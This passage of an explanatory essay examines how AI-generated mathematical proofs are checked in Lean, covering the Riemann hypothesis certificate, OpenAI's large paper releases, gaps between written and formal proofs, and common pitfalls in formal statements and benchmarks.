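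By the time the Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement, at 13:55 UTC on November 21, dozens of people had compiled the project and obtained the same export file. The statement answers yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. It reports that Comparator and con-leche both matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and that con-ron, which had declined the day before, had now checked the proof. The checkers worked on the export, so malicious code in the project could not affect them.

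The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The other four theorems passed the same matching, but the statements about L-functions were written for the release, and Mathlib's reviewers had not spent years examining them. For those statements, a match shows only that the proof establishes what is written in the challenge file, so somebody still has to read the file and check that it states the intended theorem.

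Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all five in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein started from Alpöge's published archive, searched the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, then compiled the project, listed the axioms, replayed every module and ran nanoda. All four machine checks had finished without errors by November 21. The report also prints the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they mean what a number theorist would expect. Like Sutherland, Rubinstein used Claude Code, and published the scripts and a log of the problems encountered.

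### A shorter proof, on a different Mathlib

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, and a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

The reduction made the most demanding check practical. Rubinstein ran Comparator with the `--paranoid` option. After five hours, all six kernels, official and independent, had accepted the proof, and the five statements matched the challenge. The university's cluster did not allow a sandbox, so code in the project could have tampered with the check. Sutherland ran the same check inside a sandbox and got the same result.

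The long and short proofs very probably prove the same theorems, but nobody has formally proved that they do. The file with the release's own definitions is byte-for-byte identical in both, but the proofs use different versions of Mathlib, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains. Sutherland compared these versions and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some of the definitions underneath were not, and noted that no one had formally checked the two versions for equivalence.

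Comparator doesn't settle this, because it builds the challenge on the same Mathlib as the solution. Each proof proves the Riemann hypothesis as its own Mathlib defines it. Library maintainers often rewrite definitions to make them tidier or faster, but a rewrite that changed what the zeta function is would probably break hundreds of theorems about it, and they would notice. Artificial Wasteland provides a little more evidence with a file of 32 theorems about what the clauses in the five statements do, which compiles unchanged against both versions. But a reviewer who needs certainty that two releases prove the same thing has to ask for a proof of equivalence.

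### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann proof was a single result, with a statement that experts had already vetted and many people eager to check it. The papers OpenAI had released on October 6 contained far more results, with far fewer reviewers for each. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The resulting 722 papers fall into 372 groups of related results.

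According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), the notes accompanying the release warn that results without a formalisation may contain errors and that the degree of verification varies. By mid-November, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code.

Buzzard's figures for the collection don't obviously match. The 45% of papers with Lean code would be about 325, but the Xena Project post also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, and counts the 38 or so incomplete cases among those. Both figures may be right, because several papers in the same group could share a formalised theorem, but Buzzard doesn't explain the difference. With either total, the code is missing the main theorem in about one case in eight.

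Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. Christer Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, is that the multiplicity of a ring, a whole number that measures how complicated a geometric object is at a point, never goes down when one passes from the ring to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way. But the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard still considers the corollary an impressive achievement.

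The Lean file is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`. Somebody could run Comparator on it, see a success, and conclude that a machine had verified the paper. Comparator would be working correctly, but its success would show only that the solution matches the challenge, which is Corollary 5.4. To notice the gap, a reader has to compare the challenge file with the theorem in the paper's introduction. The release's only evidence for the full conjecture is the written argument, and OpenAI advises caution about results of that kind in its own notes.

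A reviewer with hundreds of papers to check should make this comparison before running any machine check. It needs no computing power, and if the challenge turns out to be a corollary, running six kernels for five hours won't show whether the main theorem is true.

### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

Even if the Lean code proves the paper's main theorem, the paper's proof may still be wrong. People easily miss this because the paper and the code usually come out together as two versions of the same work.

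The best-studied example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth is one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can lose its smoothness, or "blow up", in finite time. According to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026), the announcement came on September 8 with a formal proof in Lean.

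There has been some argument about whether this theorem is the one that deserves the million-dollar prize. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the result seems to qualify only through a controversial loophole. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, instead ask whether the Lean code confirms the argument in OpenAI's paper.

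Bastounis and colleagues start with a toy example. Suppose somebody tries to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 by factorising it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the factorisation gives −1, but p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof the user submitted is still wrong.

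In another test, they supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices that used a change of coordinates. The model left out that step and proved the result more directly. The outcome is fine, except that the Lean code doesn't show whether the change of coordinates was legitimate.

This happens because the usual procedure never tests whether the Lean code follows the written proof. The AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, and can revise its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement. If the written proof has a gap, the system can succeed only by finding a way around it.

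#### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared two passages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the code. One is Lemma 8.6, which solves the equation Nφ = F on a torus (here, a square with its opposite edges joined). F is a given function, and N is the derivative in one fixed, slanted direction. To bound φ and its first m derivatives, the paper requires bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the first m + 5.

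The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Three effects determine how large each wave can be in the solution:

- Solving the equation can make a wave larger by a factor of about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of the solution can make it larger by a further factor of |k|ᵐ.
- Each derivative of F that has a known bound makes the wave smaller by a factor of |k|.

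With m + 4 derivatives, the waves therefore shrink at least as fast as |k|ᵐ⁺¹/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³. That is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions, so the paper's bound follows. The Lean proof instead uses a general-purpose lemma that makes the waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

So the paper's estimate looks correct, and the Lean theorem is weaker. The proof still works with the weaker version because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as the proof needs. But the Lean code does not confirm the estimate printed in the paper.

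#### A different route through the pressure

The other passage differs more. It belongs to the paper's lemma that two solutions of the same equations must have the same velocity. The proof fades out the difference between the two velocities beyond a distance of roughly R, and it requires a bound on the pressure's contribution in the region where the difference fades.

In the paper, this bound depends only on B, which measures how large the difference is. In the Lean code, it also depends on A, which measures how quickly the difference varies from place to place. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but removing A would require a bound on A in terms of B. A reader therefore can't derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

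The two proofs split the integral differently and use different tools. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that connect the pressure to the velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, plus a standard inequality, which introduces A. A textbook citation can't replace a proof in Lean, so the AI system may have chosen this approach because it left less to prove. The formal result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's bound allows for exceptional moments.

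#### What the mismatch means for the theorem

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Lean accepted a complete proof of blow-up that uses the weaker estimates, so those estimates are enough. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

Because of this mismatch, a mathematician who builds on the four-derivative estimate from Lemma 8.6 is relying on the written argument alone. So is a referee who skips the pressure estimate, thinking Lean has checked it. OpenAI described its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. That is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but it isn't accurate for these two estimates.

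Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude from their examples that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They go too far when they write that the correctness of the formal proof gives no information about the correctness of the written one. Any written proof of a false theorem must contain a fatal error, and the Lean proof shows that this theorem is true. Where a lemma in the code matches one in the paper, the paper's lemma is also true. The paper may still contain a false lemma, or a true lemma with a faulty proof. Such errors are often repairable, but a reader who wants to learn the argument or reuse part of it needs to know about them.

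It is also unclear how common the mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues present two examples from a paper of more than 120 pages but give no rate. They expect to find many more in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but they base this on only a preliminary look.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the two mismatches in a way that could be useful to reviewers. They told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about a particular passage and asked it to point out discrepancies between the paper and the code. Each time, it answered in a little over three minutes and gave page and line numbers. A prompt like that encourages a model to find fault, so its answers need checking. They checked these two by hand, and describe such work as delicate and very time-consuming.

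Bastounis and colleagues point out that if an AI system replaced the written proof with a new one based on the Lean code, somebody would then have to confirm that the new text is faithful to the code. This is the original problem in the opposite direction, although the new text should at least start from a valid argument.

The Riemann hypothesis is now at this stage. Rubinstein has drafted a guide to the proof for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the argument into fourteen components and links each step to the Lean source, so that a reader can at least look up what the code proves at that point. The Lean certificate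 doesn't cover either text, so mathematicians will have to find any mistakes by reading them.

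## Definitional choices that change what a theorem says

After a program has matched a proof to its challenge file, a person still has to read that file. Lean's notation looks so much like ordinary mathematics that readers can easily miss the places where it means something else.

### Number types and default values

Every number in Lean has a type, and the result of a calculation depends on it. ℤ stands for the integers, which include the negative whole numbers:

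```
example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : (2 - 3 : ℤ) = -1 := rfl
example : (1 / 2 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
```

The fake Goldbach theorem relied on the first line. The last line holds because division of whole numbers drops the remainder.

The type isn't always visible. If x is a real number, `x ^ (1 / 2)` looks like the square root of x, but Lean by default treats the exponent as a natural number, so 1 / 2 rounds down to 0 and the expression equals 1 for every x. The position of a type conversion, which Lean displays as an upward arrow, also matters. If a and b are natural numbers, ↑(a - b) is never negative, but ↑a - ↑b can be.

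Default values are a different hazard. A function in Lean must have a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one wherever mathematicians leave the function undefined. These three statements are all true in Lean (proofs omitted):

```
example (x : ℝ) : x / 0 = 0
example : ∑' n : ℕ, (1 / (n + 1) : ℝ) = 0
example : deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 = 0
```

The convention saves work because the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, so nobody has to prove first that c isn't 0. It causes no contradiction, because rules that fail at 0, such as a/a = 1, still require a to be non-zero. But it can make a statement true for the wrong reason. The second line is about the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but has the sum 0 in Lean. A theorem that the sum of some series is below 100 therefore doesn't show that the series converges. A theorem stated with Mathlib's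 `HasSum` does, because `HasSum` means that the series converges to a given number.

The third line concerns the function |x|, which has no derivative at 0 because its graph has a corner there. Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 wherever none exists. Under this convention, the familiar theorem that a function is constant if its derivative is 0 everywhere becomes false. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point has derivative 0 everywhere else, and Mathlib also assigns it 0 at the jump. A correct Lean version of the theorem needs a separate hypothesis that the function is differentiable. For each division, root, infinite sum or derivative in a statement, a reviewer should look for the hypothesis that makes it meaningful, or for a reason why the default value does no harm.

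### The order of quantifiers

```
∀ x : ℝ, ∃ n : ℕ, x < n
∃ n : ℕ, ∀ x : ℝ, x < n
```

The first line means that for every real number there is a larger natural number, which is true. The second means that a single natural number is larger than every real number, which is false. In the first line, n comes after x, so n may depend on x.

Kallel and El Louadi present the Kepler conjecture as the clearest documented case of a formal statement with its quantifiers in the wrong order. The case is weaker than they suggest. The formal statement, written for the proof assistant HOL Light, describes a packing by the set V of the centres of its balls, each of radius 1. In ordinary notation it is:

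> For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a unit ball, so dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the density inside a container of radius r, apart from some balls that stick out at the edge. The bound then becomes π/√18 + c/r. The first term, about 0.74, is the density of the usual cannonball pile, and the second approaches zero as the container grows.

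Since c comes after V, it can differ between packings. Scharf (2017) pointed this out in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, but also wrote that the bound as stated implies the Kepler conjecture. For any one packing c is fixed, so c/r tends to zero as r grows, however large c is. The order does matter if, like Scharf, you want a single constant to bound how many balls fit into a container of finite size. For any packing of 50 balls, c = 50 satisfies the formula for every r ≥ 1, so the theorem puts no limit on how tightly they can be packed.

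Thomas Hales, who led the formalisation, agrees with the description. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), he writes that c depends on the packing in the theorem as stated but can be chosen independently of it, and he cites Scharf's informal value of 24,373. Flyspeck's announcement, *AnnouncingCompletion*, had already spelled out the order of the quantifiers in words. So the formal theorem expresses the Kepler conjecture, and Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they write that the intended statement requires one constant for all packings. A stronger theorem with a single constant was available, but the formal proof doesn't provide it.

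Hales also chose to count balls in the same statement instead of measuring volumes. This seems a good choice because the reader doesn't have to check a library's definition of volume, although they do have to accept the short, informal argument above about dividing by r³.

### Universe levels

Lean sorts types into levels called universes (`Type`, `Type 1`, `Type 2` and so on) because a type of all types would lead to a contradiction. Anyone who writes "for every set" in Lean has to choose a level.

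```
∃ A : Type 1, ∀ B : Type, Nonempty (B ↪ A)
```

The hooked arrow means a one-to-one map, so this looks like the claim that some set contains a copy of every set. Cantor proved that no such set exists. The Lean statement is still true because B ranges only over the lowest universe, while A comes from the next universe up.

A real example is the claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, one of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The conjecture concerns groups with property (T), a condition on a group's representations, which are the ways it can act by rotations and reflections on a Hilbert space (a possibly infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles). A group has property (T) if, whenever it barely moves some vectors in such a space, it leaves some non-zero vector fixed. Kallel and El Louadi noticed that OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in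 the same universe as the group. They call this a question for an expert, not a defect.

For countable groups, the restriction is harmless. Suppose a representation in a higher universe violates the condition because it has vectors that the group barely moves but none that it fixes. Countably many of the barely moved vectors are enough for a violation, and the group moves them to countably many others. The subspace they all generate is small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe. It has no fixed vector because the whole space has none, so the copy also violates the condition. An author who makes a choice like this could explain the argument in a comment or, better, prove it as a lemma.

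### Conditions that are always false or always true

If no object meets a theorem's hypotheses, the theorem is true but empty:

```
theorem empty (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 7 < n) : RiemannHypothesis := by
  exfalso; omega
```

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both below 5 and above 7, Lean can derive any conclusion from them. Contradictions in real projects are harder to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The formaliser wanted N to be the shortest period of a sequence, and so required that no smaller number be a period. But in Lean every sequence has period 0, because shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. No positive N could meet the requirement, so the problem had a trivial proof. An author can rule out contradictory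 hypotheses by giving an example that satisfies all of them and having Lean check it.

A missing hypothesis, by contrast, makes a statement cover more cases, so the statement is either false or more general than its source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise in the benchmark ProofNet. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space (the vectors that T sends to zero). The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional" but is still true, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that hypothesis essential. By the axiom of choice, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space will serve as U. The original exercise therefore follows from the Lean version.

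Suspicion of empty definitions can also go too far. Soon after the release of the Riemann proof, a critic named Nielsen found that one of its geometric conditions is defined as `True` and concluded that the whole proof was a tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the project and traced the theorem's dependencies. The proof does use the empty condition, as Nielsen said, and does not use a more substantial version of it. It creates a certificate that the condition holds and passes it along, but Schiller found no step that draws a conclusion from the certificate.

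But the condition does not appear in the theorem's statement, and a pointless step does not invalidate a proof. Schiller also wrote out the Riemann hypothesis in full, without using Mathlib's name for it, and Lean accepted the release's theorem as a proof of that statement.

The effect of an empty definition depends on where it occurs. A theorem is worthless if its conclusion always holds or if one of its hypotheses never holds. A hypothesis that always holds is harmless because it adds no restriction. A condition of either kind that appears only inside the proof does not change what the theorem means.

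### What Lean fills in

Mathematicians leave a lot unsaid, and Lean lets them. When a statement mentions the length of a vector, Lean looks up which notion of length the library has registered for that type:

```
example : ‖((3, 4) : ℝ × ℝ)‖ = 4
```

In Mathlib, the default length of a pair of real numbers is the larger of the two coordinates' absolute values, so (3, 4) has length 4 rather than the 5 given by Pythagoras. The set of pairs with length 1 is then a square, and a theorem that seems to be about the unit circle is about that square. To get the usual length, an author has to use a different type, `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`. Both types use the notation `‖x‖`, so the notation alone doesn't show which length is in use.

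Authors can also supply too much structure. In Lean, `(R : Type) [Ring R] [Field R]` gives R two unrelated additions and two unrelated multiplications, although it looks like it describes a ring that is also a field. A formula such as `a + b` may use either addition.

Spelling mistakes can go unreported as well:

```
theorem small (eps : ℝ) (h : 0 < eps) : ∃ δ : ℝ, 0 < δ ∧ δ < epz
```

The last word should be `eps`. Under the default setting that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, Lean treats `epz` as a new variable that can be any real number. The hypothesis that `eps` is positive doesn't constrain `epz`, and the statement is false when `epz` is −1. They recommend turning the setting off with `set_option autoImplicit false`, so that Lean reports the unknown name as an error.

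Finally, a familiar name may not be the library's:

```
namespace Demo
def Prime (n : ℕ) : Prop := 2 ≤ n
theorem prime_four : Prime 4 := by show 2 ≤ 4; omega
end Demo
```

Between the first and last lines, `Prime` means `Demo.Prime`, and 4 counts as "prime". Comparator won't flag this if the challenge file contains the same definition. Such redefinitions are usually innocent. According to Kallel and El Louadi, one of OpenAI's August results, on a problem that matters to cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

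### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

This is Mathlib's definition, with a comment on each clause (Lean ignores anything after `--`):

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is 0 at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is none of −2, −4, −6 and so on,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
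    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then s has real part 1/2
```

ℂ stands for the complex numbers, ¬ means "not", and `s.re` is the real part of s.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the points s where zeta is 0, so its formal statement depends on how zeta is defined. Textbooks often introduce zeta as the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only where the real part of s is greater than 1. If the formal definition used Lean's infinite sum, which defaults to 0 when a series diverges, zeta would be 0 everywhere outside that region and the hypothesis would be false, with s = 0 as one of many counterexamples. `riemannZeta` is defined as the function that extends the series to the rest of the plane. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this construction, which keeps the extended functions separate from the series and sets only the series to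 0 where it doesn't converge.

**s is not a trivial zero.** Zeta is 0 at every negative even number, and the conjecture is about the other zeros. Without this clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample. The type of n also matters. Because n is a natural number, starting at 0, −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the type were `n : ℂ` instead, every complex number s would equal −2(n + 1) for n = −s/2 − 1. The clause would then exclude every s, leaving a formal statement that holds vacuously and can be proved in one line.

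**s is not 1.** The zeta function has no value at 1 because it grows without limit nearby, but Mathlib has to give it one. Mathlib's construction subtracts 1/(1 − s) from a function that is well behaved everywhere. At s = 1 the subtracted term is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0, so zeta gets the value (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the clause excluding 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Lean's default value for the zeta function at 1 had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero, and the formal statement would have been false because the real part of 1 is not 1/2. The default value is about −0.977, so the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, and Artificial Wasteland gives a Lean proof of this. The clause is still worth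 keeping because it saves readers from looking up an arbitrary value.

### The release's statements about L-functions

The release's statements about Dirichlet L-functions need the same careful reading. A Dirichlet character χ modulo N assigns a complex number to each integer. It repeats every N integers, it respects multiplication, and it is 0 exactly at the integers that share a factor with N. Its L-function extends the series χ(1) + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …, just as zeta extends the series with 1 in place of each χ(n). The release states the generalized hypothesis like this, again with comments added:

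```
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (N : ℕ) [NeZero N]                      -- for every modulus N except 0,
    (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N) (s : ℂ),   -- every character χ modulo N and every s,
    0 < s.re → s.re < 1 →                   -- if s has real part strictly between 0 and 1
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 →  -- and the L-function of χ is 0 at s,
    s.re = 1 / 2                            -- then s has real part 1/2
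```

The statement uses two strict inequalities to confine s to a vertical strip and does not list the trivial zeros. If the first inequality were `0 ≤ s.re`, the statement would be false. A counterexample is the character modulo 2 that is 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even ones. Its L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), and the factor in brackets is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 2πik/log 2 for every integer k. The L-function therefore has a column of zeros with real part 0, spaced about 9.06 apart.

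That character is imprimitive: apart from the extra factor, its L-function is just zeta. The release has another version of the statement for primitive characters only, those that don't come from a smaller modulus in this way, and it needs the strict inequality too. Consider the character modulo 5 with χ(1) = χ(4) = 1 and χ(2) = χ(3) = −1. For any character modulo N, other than the one that takes only the values 0 and 1, the L-function at 0 is

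L(χ, 0) = −(1/N)(1·χ(1) + 2·χ(2) + … + N·χ(N)).

Here that is −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0. The same cancellation occurs for every such character that is even (χ(−1) = 1), because a and N − a have the same χ-value.

Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, an independent Lean version for primitive characters, is consistent with this. It lists the trivial zeros explicitly, and the list includes 0 for even characters other than 1. It safely omits a clause about s = 1, because zeta is the only one of these functions with a pole there, and its default value at that point isn't 0.

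A faithful translation can easily get this inequality wrong. Azizisearch's *Dirichlet L function*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, places the non-trivial zeros in the strip 0 ≤ Re(s) ≤ 1, which is correct because the article has already excluded the trivial zeros. A formaliser who copied the strip without that exclusion would get a false statement. Like the false Fermat statement, it would have no proof, so a reviewer of a proved theorem has to worry more about whether the strict inequality leaves out zeros that the hypothesis should cover. It doesn't, since the zeros to the left of the strip and on its left edge are all trivial or come from extra factors like 1 − 2⁻ˢ.

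The L-functions have no genuine zeros on the right edge. The strict inequality there only excludes s = 1, where some L-functions have a pole and the formal definition therefore assigns a default value.

The release's remaining statement is that no L-function is 0 where the real part of s is greater than 1/2, provided that `χ ≠ 1 ∨ s ≠ 1`. The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition excludes only the pole. With "and" instead, the theorem would be true but would not cover zeta, whose character is 1, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

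### How often statements are wrong

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of problems in both ordinary language and Lean that researchers use to test AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 competition problems in miniF2F, one of the most popular benchmarks, and found that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove. Many of the others were too easy because the formaliser had left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or given away the answer.

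These errors distorted the reported scores. Developers had claimed 97% accuracy for the best AI translator and about 69% for the best prover, so the two together should have solved roughly two thirds of the problems. When Ospanov and colleagues had people check that each proved theorem matched the original problem, the best pair solved about 36%. Errors in the benchmark caused part of the gap, and the best result rose to 70% on the corrected version. The translators' reported accuracy also contributed, because it was based on evaluations by other AI models. An automated judge accepted the translator Herald's translations for 97.5% of the test problems, while human experts accepted them for 62.7%.

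Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered more ground with less human reading. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all. When a program finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor isn't 0, and issues a warning if it can't. There were 4,833 warnings, mostly of these kinds:

| Pattern | Warnings |
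|---|---|
| Division by a possible zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 |
| Root, logarithm or similar function outside its domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division | 538 |
| Axiom in the problem file | 199 |
| Counterexample to the statement | 79 |

These figures aren't error rates, because a warning is not necessarily an error and the 13 versions overlap. The programs proved a fault in 398 cases, but half of those are the axioms, all from one benchmark. That leaves about 200 proven faults in 10,000 statements. The true number must be higher, since the programs can't check whether a statement without such faults matches its source. Human review also misses faults. The two versions of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected by hand still contained eight proven faults each.

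Faults in formal statements can lower or raise AI provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults, none of which two AI provers had solved. One prover then solved three, and the other solved two. They also describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

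How well AI systems translate depends on how they are used. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compared three models writing a Lean statement in a single attempt with the same models working as agents that could search the library and respond to Lean's error messages. The share of acceptable statements was 20% to 33% for single attempts and 58% to 65% for agents. These figures are more relevant to a release of several hundred papers at once than to a prominent result like the Riemann hypothesis, where they don't apply directly because many experts have read the statement.

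Benchmark problems mostly use definitions already in the library, but research often needs new ones. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) examines how well an AI agent chooses them. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. Within nine days, the agent completed a formal proof of about 5,000 lines, including 62 definitions of its own. One of the two researchers, an expert in Mathlib, reviewed the code and judged that the agent had done only one of those definitions properly.

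The reviewer's complaint was that most of the definitions were too narrow to reuse or pointless, not that they were false. One named the condition that n is less than the dimension of a space, which the library can already express with a "less than" sign. After the review, the agent made nearly all the specific changes requested, but its definitions did not noticeably improve. This is one reviewer's opinion of one project, and it concerns usefulness more than correctness. None of the 62 definitions could affect what the theorem means, because Ilin and Nugent had written the statement themselves, using only definitions from Mathlib, to prevent the agent from making the theorem trivial.

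## How much a reviewer has to read

To find out what a theorem means, a reviewer has to read its formal statement and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reviewer can stop at definitions that other people have already reviewed, which in Lean usually means those in Mathlib. The reviewer doesn't need to read the rest of the project, even if it runs to millions of lines.

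### Finding the definitions that matter

This small project proves that there is a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above 10:

```
import Mathlib

def Gap (k p : ℕ) : Prop := p.Prime ∧ (p + k).Prime
def Twin (p : ℕ) : Prop := Gap 2 p
def witness : ℕ := 11

theorem witness_twin : Twin witness := by
  norm_num [Twin, Gap, witness]

theorem exists_twin : ∃ p : ℕ, 10 < p ∧ Twin p :=
  ⟨witness, by decide, witness_twin⟩
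```

The statement of the last theorem uses `Twin`, which uses `Gap`, which uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number. The proof uses `witness` and `witness_twin`. With an arrow from each item to whatever it uses, the graph looks like this:

```
exists_twin, statement → Twin → Gap → Nat.Prime (Mathlib, stop)
exists_twin, proof     → witness, witness_twin
```

A reviewer needs only the first row. For a project of any size, a program can compute that row in three steps:

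1. Start with the names in the theorem's statement.
2. Drop the names that come from a reviewed library.
3. For each remaining definition, add the names it uses and go back to step 2, until no new names appear.

A reviewer can skip the second row because nothing in it can change the theorem's meaning. If the author had typed 13 for `witness`, Lean would have rejected the proof, since 15 isn't prime. With 17, Lean would have accepted it, and the theorem would still mean that there are twin primes above 10. A mistake in `Gap` is more dangerous. If it used "or" (∨) in place of "and" (∧), the last theorem would look the same, but 13 would count as a twin prime.

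The reviewer can skip lemmas for the same reason, with one exception. A definition can take c to be one of the numbers that a lemma proves to exist. Nothing is then known about c except what the lemma states, so the reviewer has to read the lemma's statement, but not its proof. Lean also inserts some definitions that don't appear in the source text, such as its default notion of a vector's length, so the program has to work from the compiled statement.

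Comparator follows the same links but continues into Mathlib, because a machine can compare everything. A person can't read that much, but can stop sooner when more of the statement's terms are already defined in Mathlib.

### OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, two months before its much larger collection. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI put the proofs in ten files and the statements in twelve separate challenge files.

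Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The longest challenge file is under 11 kilobytes. The one for Connes's rigidity conjecture has 223 lines, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

The twelve files contain 218 local definitions in support of 38 theorem statements. The result on non-sofic groups needs only 3, while the one on spherical codes has 60 for 4 theorems. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term, and few people can both do that for a term like "group von Neumann algebra" and read Lean.

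Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis. Neither comes from mathematics, but counting bytes and definitions doesn't require a mathematician. Their totals agree with their ratio. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the same separation of proofs from challenges and reports no placeholders in the ten main files. The counts are Kallel and El Louadi's own, and they concede that a count treats easy and hard definitions alike.

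They also criticise the release for not using library definitions. That is fair only where the library defines the notion in question. For some research topics it doesn't, so authors have to write the definition themselves.

Kallel and El Louadi argue more broadly that this reading limits how many AI-written results mathematics can absorb. If a specialist needs *a* hours to check one statement, and the specialists in a field have *H* hours a year to spare, they can check *H/a* statements a year, however many proofs arrive. Kallel and El Louadi see nothing that would bring *a* close to zero. Shared definitions would at least reduce it, because once somebody has reviewed a definition of property (T) and put it in a library, later reviewers don't have to check it again. Kallel and El Louadi partly concede this when they recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

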